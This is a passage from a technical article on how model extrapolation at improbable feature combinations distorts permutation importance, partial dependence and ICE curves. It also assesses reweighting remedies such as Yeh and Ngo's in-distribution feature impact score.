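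Predictions can become absurd farther from the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces confident, badly wrong predictions to the outermost linear pieces of a network, which extend indefinitely into regions without data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that some training sets lead infinitely wide ReLU networks to make unbounded predictions. They also proved that a single layer normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a layer, keeps the expected prediction bounded. When they fitted small networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, the ordinary networks continued the local trend past the edge of the data. The normalized ones leveled off, which prevents absurd predictions but was wrong for the straight line.

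*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a third pattern, in which predictions often drift toward a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. These findings come from different architectures and tasks, so an analyst can't assume that any one of them describes a given network. They also concern inputs that move farther away from the data, whereas a shuffled value always comes from the data. Most phantom points lie in gaps between real records, like the empty corner, and there the disagreement among networks is the more relevant finding.

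### Whether more data helps

If the empty corner contained records, trees would have something to split on there. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what happens to a forest's permutation importance as the number of records grows without limit. They assumed that the joint density stays between two positive constants, the same condition that Paillard and colleagues needed, and that the trees learn the true function. If that function is a sum of separate effects $m_j(x_j)$, then

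$$\text{PI}_j \to 2\,\text{Var}\big(m_j(X_j)\big)$$

For a linear rule this is $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, exactly the score in the table. A forest's inflated scores would therefore be a finite-sample error that disappears with enough data. (One common implementation uses different shuffles for different trees and averages the predictions before measuring the error, and its scores converge to half this value.)

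The amount of data needed can be very large. In the ten-feature simulation, shuffling puts a sixteenth of the records, or 125 out of 2,000, in the corner where $x_1$ is in its top quarter and $x_2$ in its bottom quarter. At a correlation of 0.9, the normal distribution behind the copula implies that about one in 15,000 real records lands there, so most datasets of 2,000 records will have none. With 15,000 records, the corner would hold about one real record and some 940 shuffled ones. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover this simulation, because the density falls to zero at the very tip of the corner.

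If the support has holes, more records will not fill them. A forest may then have to predict in regions without training records, and Bénard and colleagues note that neither its predictions nor its importance scores need converge to the right values. The general limit of an importance score also contains a term that increases with the dependence between features and that interactions can amplify. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for this term. More data can correct the forest's predictions without making such a score easier to interpret.

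A recent benchmark shows that extra training rows can help very little when they don't cover the region being tested. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into programs and used each to generate a table of inputs and exact answers. They trained models on the rows with lower answers and tested them on the fifth with the highest answers. With 128 rows per table, 96 percent of the test answers were above every training answer, yet in 82 percent of the test rows, each main input was within its own training range. Like many phantom points, these rows combined ordinary values in unusual ways.

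Tree ensembles average training outcomes, so none of the four that Cheng and colleagues tested could predict above the training maximum. At most 0.2 percent of their rounded predictions were correct. TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for small tables, followed the trend much better, explaining 76 percent of the variance in the median table. But only 7.8 percent of its predictions were exactly right, compared with 39.5 percent when the test rows were a random sample. Increasing the number of rows from 128 to 2,048 raised its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on the random samples and by 0.4 points on the high answers.

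The tables did contain enough information. Using the same 128-row samples, a program that searches for formulas answered every high question correctly in 72 of the 100 tables. It succeeded because its building blocks, such as addition and multiplication, matched how the answers were generated. A linear model extrapolates well in the ten-feature simulation for the same reason. The benchmark is a harsher test than shuffling because it is designed to select the largest answers.

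### House prices and bike rentals

A linear model loses its advantage when the true relationship isn't linear. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* compares three models on the Boston housing data: a neural network, a random forest, and a linear regression that also includes the product of every pair of features. The regression was by far the worst at extrapolating, even though it was the most accurate on test data, where it explained 92 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the neural network and 80 percent for the random forest.

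In that regression, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. House values, measured in thousands of dollars, have a variance of only 84, so predicting the average value everywhere would have been much more accurate than the model was on the shuffled records. A restricted shuffle that kept the new values consistent with the other features raised the error by only 0.72, though another restricted method still raised it by 54.

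Shapley values went wrong in the same way. For one record with an actual value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the tax rate received a Shapley value of 448. The calculation included a phantom point for which the regression predicted about −1,000, or minus a million dollars.

The network's score for highway access was about four times as high under free shuffling as under the first restricted method, and the forest changed least. This reverses the order in the ten-feature simulation because the models extrapolate differently. A product of two features can become very large when their values form an unusual pair, while a forest can never predict outside the range of its training outcomes. This limits the size of the forest's errors, but they can still be large enough to rank features in the wrong order. A model's accuracy on real records does not predict how it will extrapolate or how large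 these errors will be.

Hooker and colleagues also trained a random forest on real data, predicting the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They ranked the features first by ordinary permutation importance, then by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled a feature and trained a new forest on the altered data. Many features had similar ranks in both, but temperature was important in the first ranking and quite unimportant in the second. An analyst choosing features by ordinary importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

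Extrapolation may not fully explain why temperature dropped in the second ranking. The data also record the season, the month and how warm the air felt, so a new forest can use these in place of the thermometer reading, just as Breiman's forests could use one of two identical features in place of the other. Temperature would probably have dropped even if the first forest had predicted perfectly for every improbable combination of features. The simulations are better evidence of extrapolation error because their correct scores are known.

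## How even weighting distorts partial dependence and ICE curves

A wrong prediction for an improbable combination barely affects a model's test accuracy, because few test records have that combination. It can affect a partial dependence curve far more, because the combination may be many times more common among the points averaged to compute the curve than in real data.

### The weight ratio

Write $x_S$ for the feature that the analyst varies and $x_C$ for the rest. If the grid values follow the feature's own distribution, the grid contains each combination with density $p(x_S)\,p(x_C)$. Real data contain it with density $p(x_S, x_C)$. Compared with an average over real data, the PD curve therefore multiplies the weight of each combination by

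$$w(x_S, x_C) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_C)}{p(x_S, x_C)} = \frac{p(x_C)}{p(x_C \mid x_S)}$$

The second form concerns a single point on the curve, so the choice of grid values doesn't matter. At any one value of $x_S$, the PD average weights the other features by $p(x_C)$, but in records that have that value, those features follow $p(x_C \mid x_S)$.

If the features are independent, the ratio is 1 everywhere. Friedman considered using the conditional weights instead but decided against it, because the curve would then also include the effects of features associated with $x_S$.

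When feature values are equally common on their own, the ratio is largest for the combinations that are rarest in real data. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 0.07 at (2, 2), which combines two fairly unusual values that tend to occur together. It rises to about 3,500 at (1, −1), where both values are ordinary but hardly ever occur together. Paillard and colleagues rely on $C^2/c$ as an upper bound on this ratio. Outside the support, the ratio has no upper bound because its denominator is zero.

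*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates the problem with 200 records scattered around the line $x_2 = x_1$ between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each feature. Among records with $x_1 = 0.3$, about 95 percent should have an $x_2$ between 0.16 and 0.44. The PD curve at 0.3 averages over the whole range of $x_2$, so roughly 70 percent of its weight falls outside that interval.

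### Four cells

For example, suppose two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, usually agree, and the true outcome equals $x_1$. A model predicts the outcome correctly everywhere except at $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, where it predicts 3 instead of 1.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of real data | Share of PD weight | Weight ratio | True outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
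| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature equals 1 in half of the data, so partial dependence gives each of the four combinations of feature values a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two of these combinations together hold 10 percent of the data but get half the weight.

Under the true rule, the PD curve for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1. For the fitted model it starts at 0 as well, but its value at $x_1 = 1$ is

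$$\text{PD}(1) = 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$$

The apparent effect of $x_1$ has doubled. The mean absolute error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on real data but 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on the grid, because the faulty cell has five times as much weight on the grid as in the data.

An analyst who checked this model's squared error would notice a problem, because it is 0.2 while the outcome's variance is 0.25. If the rare combinations were even rarer, the error would be harder to detect in testing, but the PD curve would be just as wrong. Suppose the two rare cells each hold 0.5 percent of the data instead of 5 percent. The squared error falls to 0.02, so the model explains 92 percent of the variance, and the mean absolute error is 0.01. The PD curve still rises from 0 to 2, because each feature is still 1 half the time.

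Apley found much the same with fitted models. In one experiment, the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, and Apley trained a small neural network on each of 50 datasets like the one above. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance, close to the theoretical value of 97.2. Even so, many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to help much in understanding either feature.

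A decision tree fitted to a noise-free version of the data made more systematic errors. Its predictions were too high where $x_1$ was low and $x_2$ high, and too low where $x_1$ was high and $x_2$ low. Neither corner contained any data, and the errors there flattened the PD curve for $x_1$ and steepened the one for $x_2$.

### Errors at the far end of the curve

An ICE curve doesn't average over records, so an error at a phantom point stays on the curves that pass through it. In the four-cell example, all records with $x_2 = 1$ share a correct curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Those with $x_2 = 0$ share a curve that rises from 0 to 3. The error on that curve is at $x_1 = 1$, but nine in ten of its records have $x_1 = 0$, where the prediction is right.

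Fitted models tend to follow this pattern because training corrects predictions near real records but has little influence elsewhere. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, ICE curves matched the true relationship reasonably well where there was data but could differ greatly from it outside that range.

Analysts usually take differences in slope as a sign of interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Raising $x_1$ adds 3 to the faulty model's prediction when $x_2$ is 0 but only 1 when $x_2$ is 1, so the model does contain an interaction, although the true rule has none.

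Now suppose the model makes a second mistake and predicts 2 instead of 0 at (0, 1). The curves become:

| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Records with $x_2 = 1$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| PD curve | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The two ICE curves cross, and neither has the right slope, but their average does because the errors cancel. An analyst who looked only at the PD curve would get the correct effect of $x_1$ from a model that is wrong about it for every record. Plotting the ICE curves reveals the differing slopes, but a real interaction could produce the same picture. In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the features were independent and a real interaction made half the curves rise and half fall.

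### False interactions

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) measured how often extrapolation misleads a method that searches for interactions in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. The method groups records so that the ICE curves within each group have similar shapes. In their test, the outcome rose with $x_1$ when $x_3$ was positive and fell with $x_1$ otherwise, so the correct grouping was by $x_3$.

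They trained neural networks on 1,000 records and repeated the experiment 30 times at each of four correlations between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Up to a correlation of 0.7, the method always chose $x_3$. At 0.9, the ICE curves were misleading more often and the method chose $x_1$ in 30 percent of the runs, even though the networks predicted better. Their error on test data had fallen from 0.152 with independent features to 0.104, close to the noise variance of 0.09.

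Two comparisons suggest that extrapolation caused the mistakes. A version of the method that used only small changes near real records chose $x_3$ every time. When Herbinger and colleagues replaced the network with a model whose formula already had the right form, the ICE version made only one mistake in 30 runs at the highest correlation. That agrees with a remark in *Model Interpretation* (2018) that extrapolation may be less serious for parametric models if there are enough data to estimate them well.

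The H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, has the same weakness because it is built from PD curves. Its square is the share of the variance in the predictions that is not reproduced by adding the PD curves for a feature and for the remaining features. In the four-cell example, the squared statistic is zero for the true rule and 0.09 / 0.54, or about 0.17, for the model with one wrong prediction. The increase is due entirely to that error, which is in a cell with 5 percent of the data.

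*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes some interactions in data on colleges as likely to be spurious. The interaction statistic was high for pairs drawn from applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates, but these features are strongly correlated and had similar rising curves. This judgment is based on looking at the plots, and the true relationship is unknown.

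### How the original ICE paper looks for extrapolation

Goldstein and colleagues saw ICE curves partly as a way to find out where a model extrapolates. They demonstrated this with an outcome

$$Y = 10X_1^2 + \mathbb{1}(X_2 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ both ranged from −1 to 1, but no record had positive values of both. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to 1,000 records and drew the ICE curves for $X_1$. They put a dot on each curve at the record's actual $X_1$ value and colored the curves by whether $X_2$ was negative. The curves for records with positive $X_2$ had no dots to the right of zero, which revealed the empty region. Those curves still rose roughly in line with $X_1^2$ in that region.

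Here the forest extrapolated sensibly, assuming the formula also holds in the empty region. A likely reason is that many of its leaves there also cover records with the same $X_1$ and a negative $X_2$, where the outcome also rises with $X_1^2$. But no real record could confirm the prediction, and Goldstein and colleagues expect other algorithms to extrapolate differently. They leave the analyst to decide whether the behavior is acceptable for the application.

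The dots alone would not have revealed the gap, because each curve has only one dot and the rest of the curve includes harmless phantom points, such as person B at age 70. The color revealed the gap because it involved just one other feature. With a dozen features, an analyst has to guess which one to color by. A gap that involves three features, like the missing yes, yes, no combination, may not show up under any single coloring.

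The method also revealed extrapolation in real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The PD curve for pH was a rising line, but for many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score first fell as pH increased and then rose, and the rising stretch contained no dots. The researchers concluded that the network had probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

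In a model of diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, the PD curve rose with triceps skin thickness. The ICE curves at the top of the plot belonged mainly to younger people, for whom high thickness was an extrapolation. So part of the average rise came from combinations of age and skin thickness that the data did not cover.

Goldstein and colleagues also devised a test of whether differently shaped curves reflect a real interaction:

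1. Fit a model in which the feature's effect simply adds to that of the others.
2. Create new outcomes by adding randomly rearranged errors to this model's predictions.
3. Train the original algorithm on the new outcomes and plot its ICE curves.
4. Repeat until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.

If there were no interaction, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The artificial datasets keep the original features, including any gaps between them, so the 19 plots made from these datasets can also contain curves distorted by extrapolation. In the depression trial, the real plot for treatment was easy to identify. In the wine data, the real plot for pH was easy to confuse with another, so the evidence of an interaction was only modest.

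Herbinger and colleagues automate a similar comparison by shuffling the outcomes, retraining the model and measuring how much the curves vary. They warn that the false-alarm rate can still exceed the chosen level when features are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one.

### What the PD curve gets right

A defender of PD curves can reply that the calculation is correct. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes the curve as the model's average prediction if everyone had a given value of the feature. For the faulty four-cell model with $x_1$ set to 1, that average is 2. The curve is therefore accurate for somebody who wants to know how $f$ behaves as a function, including at inputs that rarely occur.

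The definition of partial dependence does not assume that features are independent, although the same guide gives that assumption as its reason for advising against PD plots when features are highly correlated. The curve describes $f$ correctly whatever the correlation, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description of something else. Its height at a value $v$ may differ from the average prediction for people who actually have that value, because their other features may differ from everyone else's. Its slope may also differ from how the true outcome varies with the feature, because $f$ may be wrong at the phantom points. The four-cell curve, for example, describes the model correctly but does not match the outcome, which rises by 1.

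A PD curve can mislead even when the model makes no errors. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the function $f = (x_1 + 1)\,x_2$ and eight records with $x_1 = x_2$, spread evenly from −1 to 1. Each ICE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line whose slope is that record's $x_2$. These slopes average zero, so the PD curve is flat at zero, although the predictions for the eight records range from −0.25 to 2. The chapter calls the flat curve correct but misleading, and argues that each ICE curve should be undefined except at the record's own $x_1$, since $x_1$ cannot change while $x_2$ stays fixed.

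Because the two features are always equal, other formulas give exactly the same predictions for all eight records. Their PD curves for $x_1$ are quite different:

| Model | PD at −1 | PD at 0 | PD at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + 1)\,x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(x_2 + 1)\,x_1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1^2 + x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2^2 + x_2$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

No amount of real data can distinguish these models as long as the features remain equal. Each PD curve is correct for its own formula, but an analyst who published one as a finding about $x_1$ would only be reporting which formula the training algorithm happened to produce.

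Analysts can look for this problem by training many models and comparing the curves of those nearly as accurate as the best one. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) does this with data on the energy efficiency of buildings. The best model's PD curve for surface area lay within the group's confidence band over 90 percent of its length, and the band was narrow. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) interprets consistent curves as strong evidence of a stable effect. Where the curves diverge, it takes this as a sign that the data don't determine the model in that region.

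Consistency may be weaker evidence than that, because similar models can share an error, as random forests do in an empty corner.

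## Giving improbable points less weight

One remedy keeps every phantom point but gives the improbable ones less weight. Yeh and Ngo apply it to their measure of feature impact, which summarizes all of a feature's ICE curves in a single number.

### How the impact score works

The unweighted score is the average absolute slope of the ICE curves between neighboring grid values, multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, $\sigma_j$. With $n$ records and grid values $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$, the score is

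$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m=2}^{k}\left|\frac{\text{ICE}_i(v_m)-\text{ICE}_i(v_{m-1})}{v_m-v_{m-1}}\right|$$

In the toy model, the slopes for age average 0.16 percentage points per year. The ages 9, 40 and 70 have a standard deviation of 30.5 years, so the score is 0.16 × 30.5 = 4.9 percentage points. For a linear regression on standardized features, the score is the size of the coefficient.

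Ignoring the sign stops rising and falling curves from canceling out. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, half the curves had a slope of −5 and half had a slope of +5, so the PD curve was flat, but the average absolute slope is 5. Ignoring the sign also stops errors from canceling out. When the four-cell model made two mistakes, its ICE curves changed by +3 and −1. The PD curve still showed the correct effect of 1, but the average absolute slope is 2.

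### Weights that shrink with distance

Yeh and Ngo treat the likelihood of each point as missing data. A real record gets a likelihood of 1, and the analyst has to estimate the likelihood of a phantom point. Their estimate depends on how far the point's new value $v$ is from the record's real value $x_{ij}$:

$$L_i(v) = \lambda^{|v-x_{ij}|/\sigma_j}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

The in-distribution score is then a weighted average of the same slopes:

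$$\text{IDFI}_j = \sigma_j\,\frac{\sum_i\sum_{m=2}^{k} L_i(v_m)\,|\text{slope}_{im}|}{\sum_i\sum_{m=2}^{k} L_i(v_m)}$$

The analyst chooses $\lambda$. Setting it to 1 gives every point a weight of 1 and restores the original score, while smaller values make the weight fall faster. For a feature with a standard deviation of 20 years, an invented but plausible figure for age, the weights are:

| Change in age | Standard deviations | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
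|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5 | 87% | 71% | 32% |
| 20 years | 1 | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| 40 years | 2 | 56% | 25% | 1% |
| 61 years (9 to 70) | 3.05 | 42% | 12% | 0.1% |

Yeh and Ngo used 0.75 in their main test. At that setting, a nine-year-old's record with the age changed to 70 has 42 percent of the weight of a real record. At 0.1 it has almost no weight, but many harmless points also lose most of theirs. For example, changing a 40-year-old's age to 60 cuts the record's weight to 10 percent.

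### Which end of the step counts

A slope involves two points, and the published formula uses the weight of the upper one. This choice hardly matters if the grid values are close together. In the toy model they are 30 years apart, and the choice determines whether weighting raises or lowers the score. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the score rises from 4.9 to 5.2 using the upper points and falls to 4.7 using the lower ones. Person A has the flattest curve and is the youngest of the three, so using the upper points puts A's steps farther from A's real age and gives them less weight.

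The problem is more serious for yes/no features because they have only one step. If the four-cell model makes only its first mistake, predicting 3 instead of 1 at (1, 0), its ICE curves for $x_1$ rise by 3 when $x_2$ is 0 and by 1 when $x_2$ is 1. The unweighted average is 2, but the true effect is 1. Since $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, changing it from 0 to 1 is a move of two standard deviations, which gets a weight of 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The formula gives an average slope of 1.22, much closer to the true effect. But if the analyst had swapped 0 and 1 when coding the feature, the formula would give 2.78.

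The improvement was therefore luck. Every record's phantom point is the same distance away, so distance doesn't indicate which ones are improbable. A rule that treated both ends of the step the same way would weight every record equally and return the original answer of 2.

### Is a close point a likely one?

With numerical features, distance carries some information. Changing the age in a child's record from 9 to 10 leaves the record more believable than changing it from 9 to 70. However, the weight ignores the record's other features, which determine whether the new combination is realistic.

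Changing person A's age from 9 to 40 gives a 40-year-old who weighs 30 kg, and changing person C's age from 70 to 40 gives a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg. With the 20-year standard deviation, these points get nearly equal weights, 64 and 65 percent.

For an independent feature, all the down-weighting is unnecessary, because any of its values can occur with any values of the other features. It is also unnecessary when switching a patient's treatment in the depression trial. If half the patients received each treatment, the switch would be a move of two standard deviations and get a weight of 56 percent.

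Strongly correlated features have the opposite problem. At a correlation of 0.99 between two normal features, knowing one leaves the other with a standard deviation of only

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-0.99^2} = 0.14\,\sigma$$

Half an ordinary standard deviation is therefore about 3.5 conditional standard deviations. If the record starts at its expected value and moves that far, its density falls to about 0.2 percent of what it was, but with $\lambda$ at 0.75 the weight is still 87 percent. Yeh and Ngo's ICE plots have a similar weakness. They draw each curve as a solid line within half a standard deviation of the real value and as a dotted line beyond it, so at this correlation much of the solid part would be extrapolation.

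Weighting points by distance can even give an impossible point more weight than a real one. If an analyst encodes time of day as a sine and a cosine, midnight is (0, 1) and noon is (0, −1). Changing only the cosine of a midnight record to −1 gives noon, which gets a weight of 44 percent. Changing it to 0 gives (0, 0), which is not a time of day but gets a weight of 67 percent.

Yeh and Ngo's partial solution is to estimate a separate standard deviation for each record from its other features, instead of using one for the whole dataset. The analyst can use any estimation method, however sophisticated. At a correlation of 0.99, this reduces the weight in the example above from 87 to 36 percent, or to 0.03 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.1. It makes no difference for an independent feature, because the conditional standard deviation is the same as the ordinary one. It doesn't help with the clock either,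 because the impossible point is still closer than noon.

Giving improbable points less weight also requires the analyst to know much more about the data. Hooker and colleagues drew the plausible part of each ICE curve as a solid line, and they could calculate its limits because they had generated the data themselves. They note that finding the limits without knowing how the data were generated means estimating a conditional distribution. An analyst who can estimate that distribution well has better options than a distance weight.

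### The cervical cancer test

Yeh and Ngo tried the weights on the cervical biopsy records described earlier. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, left the other settings at their defaults, and calculated each feature's impact with and without weights. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the features.

Some of the scores, scaled to total 100, were:

| Feature | Even weights | λ = 0.75 |
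|---|---|---|
| Age at first intercourse | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Molluscum contagiosum | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Years of hormonal contraception | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Pelvic inflammatory disease | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Hepatitis B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Age | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The same eight features were the top eight in both rankings, although some swapped positions. Age's score fell by almost a quarter, but it stayed in eleventh place. A high correlation can hide changes like that in the smaller scores, because the large scores dominate the correlation.

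The test doesn't show that the weights change an analyst's conclusions, and there are at least two possible reasons. The forest's predictions at the improbable points may have been reasonable, leaving little to correct. Or the weights may have been too mild to correct much. If a feature is normally distributed and its grid values come from the data, a $\lambda$ of 0.75 leaves 91 percent of the phantom points with at least half of full weight. The average weight is 74 percent, so the weighted score can't differ much from the original unless the slopes at distant points are very unusual. Comparing several values of $\lambda$ could have helped to separate these explanations. The test would also have needed data with a known answer to show which scores were better.

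Another comparison comes closer to having one. Yeh and Ngo fitted three models that have coefficients and measured how well the impact scores matched the sizes of those coefficients:

| Model | Even weights | In-distribution weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Linear regression had to give a perfect match in both columns, because each feature's slope is the same everywhere. The gains for the other two models are the best evidence for the weights, but they may have little to do with improbable combinations. Logistic regression's predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve that is only about a fifth as steep at a probability of 0.95 as at 0.5, even though the coefficient is the same. Down-weighting distant points changes which parts of the curve count most, and that could improve the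 match even if the features were independent.

### A gap of 0.001

The high scores for rare diseases have a different cause. *Generating Feature Impact from Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, an earlier draft of the work by Gerelt-Od, Kho and colleagues, explains it in more detail using the column for hepatitis B. Of the 858 patients, 752 had a value of 0 and one had a value of 1. The other 105 values were missing and had been replaced with the average, about 0.001, during data preparation.

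The ICE curves therefore had grid values of 0, 0.001 and 1. If the predicted probability of a positive biopsy rises by 0.03 between 0 and 0.001, the slope is 30. The same rise between 0 and 1 gives a slope of 0.03. Multiplying both slopes by the feature's standard deviation, about 0.034, still leaves the first a thousand times as large as the second. In the draft, hepatitis B had 15.5 percent of the total impact and 0.13 percent of the forest's built-in importance, a 119-fold difference.

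Gerelt-Od and colleagues see this as a success for the score, since it revealed a feature that the importance ranking and the plots would both have missed. The model does seem to have learned something from whether a patient's answer was recorded, but the score attributes this to hepatitis B. The size of the score depends mainly on the tiny number that data preparation happened to insert for missing answers. A separate yes/no feature for missing answers would keep the information without creating the gap.

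Weighting by distance can't fix this, because a move of 0.001 is so short that the phantom point keeps about 99 percent of its weight. Yet the point may well be improbable, because the data cover a dozen such infections and a patient with no answer recorded for one probably has none for the others. Changing only the hepatitis B value would then produce a rare combination. In the draft, weighting reduced the raw score only from 1.80 to 1.60. In the published version, the feature's share of the total rose from 5.7 to 6.3.

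Other ways of summarizing the curves are less sensitive to small gaps. Goldstein and colleagues also plotted the slopes of ICE curves, but they smoothed each curve first. The draft suggests using evenly spaced grid values to save computation. This would avoid the gap of 0.001 but could put most of the grid where there is no data, as in the income example. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) take the standard deviation of the predictions on each curve and average it over the curves. For straight ICE curves like those in the toy model, this gives the same 4.9 points as Yeh and Ngo's score. For hepatitis B, a change of 0.03 in the prediction would remain small, because the calculation doesn't divide by the gap.

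This newer score gives equal weight to all the curves and all the values on them. Palar and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent and say their measures aren't suitable for correlated ones. The assumption is reasonable for engineers exploring designs, who can choose each dimension of an airfoil separately and simulate the result, but a hospital can't choose its patients' weights and ages separately.

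### The draft's linear weights

The draft used a different weight, which falls in a straight line with distance. It measures distance as a share of the feature's full range, and $\lambda$ is there to keep the most distant points from dropping to zero. The printed formula is

$$L_i(v) = 1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)(v-x_{ij})}{\max(x_j)-\min(x_j)} + \lambda$$

This formula can't be quite what Gerelt-Od and colleagues intended. It gives a real record a weight of $1+\lambda$ instead of 1. Because it uses the signed difference, reducing a feature raises the weight, so the oldest person's record with the age changed to the lowest gets a weight of 2, more than any real record. Taking the absolute difference and dropping the final $\lambda$ would give weights from 1 down to $\lambda$, which fits their description.

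Even in the corrected form, one extreme value can make every other distance look short. In the earlier example, 99 of the hundred people earn between \$20,000 and \$80,000, and one earns \$5 million. Moving from \$20,000 to \$80,000 covers 1.2 percent of the full range, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the weight is 99 percent. The published version instead uses the standard deviation, roughly \$490,000 here, and gives a weight of 75 percent. This is better, but the outlier also inflates the standard deviation.

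Comparing the two versions suggests that the choice of weight can greatly affect the results for individual features. In the draft, the raw score for a previous cancer diagnosis fell from 0.07 to 0.01 after weighting. In the published version, its share of the total fell only from 1.0 to 0.7. Raw scores and shares aren't directly comparable, but the relative drop is much larger in the draft. Gerelt-Od and colleagues proposed basing future weights on the actual distribution of the data.

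### Weights based on density

The published score leaves room for that. In slides presenting the work, Yeh and Ngo note that it accepts "arbitrarily complicated likelihood functions". One candidate is the inverse of the weight ratio from the previous section:

$$\frac{1}{w(x_S,x_C)} = \frac{p(x_S,x_C)}{p(x_S)\,p(x_C)}$$

The grid contains each combination $w$ times as often as real data do, so multiplying by $1/w$ corrects for the difference. An independent feature correctly gets a weight of 1 everywhere. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the weight is about 15 at (2, 2) and 1/3,500 at (1, −1). Rescaling either feature changes the weight's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density thresholds does not apply.

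Hooker published a related method in 2007, before Yeh and Ngo's score. As Apley describes it, the method splits a model's function into separate effects and interactions and uses the joint density as a weight, so extrapolated predictions have little or no influence. Apley objects that such methods are far more cumbersome to carry out than PD curves. Estimating a joint density is also hard with 32 features and only 858 records.

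Perfect density weights would not correct the four-cell example, either. Each ICE curve has one step, between a common combination and a rare one. A rule that treats both ends of the step alike therefore gives the two curves equal weight, and the average stays at 2. The data contain very little evidence about what happens when $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ doesn't, and reweighting predictions can't add any.

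An analyst can also apply weights earlier, during training. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) weight real training records instead of phantom points. They use an estimate of $w$ itself, which gives records with rare combinations more weight, not less. This makes the feature under study approximately independent of the others in the weighted data. They recompute the weights for each feature at every split in a decision tree, or for selected features in each batch of a neural network's training data.

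They use random forests trained on five features to show why this might help. Two features affected the outcome and had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while the other three had no effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with everything else. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, a standard importance score based on the trees' splits ranked the three useless features above the two that mattered. In further simulations, the weighted training consistently improved the importance scores and often improved accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

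The drawback is that a few records can dominate the training. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the four-cell data, records in the rare cells have a weight of 5 and the rest 0.56, so 1,000 records are equivalent to about 360 evenly weighted ones. If the rare cells each hold 0.5 percent of the data instead of 5 percent, that number falls to about 40. Fröhlich and colleagues let the analyst set a minimum effective sample size and spread the largest weights over the other records until the data meet it. Raising the minimum makes predictions more accurate but makes it harder to separate useful features from useless ones. No choice of minimum helps with a combination that no training record has.

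### Scores from an anomaly detector

When a density is too hard to estimate, a model trained to recognize unusual inputs might replace it. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, use such a model with methods that explain an image classifier by covering parts of a picture. Their detector gives each altered image an "inlier score", which is 1 for the original, 0 for a completely gray image and usually something in between for the rest. They prefer this to discarding images below a threshold, because a threshold treats all the images above it alike and is difficult for users to choose. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) instead uses closeness to choose the reference records for Shapley values.

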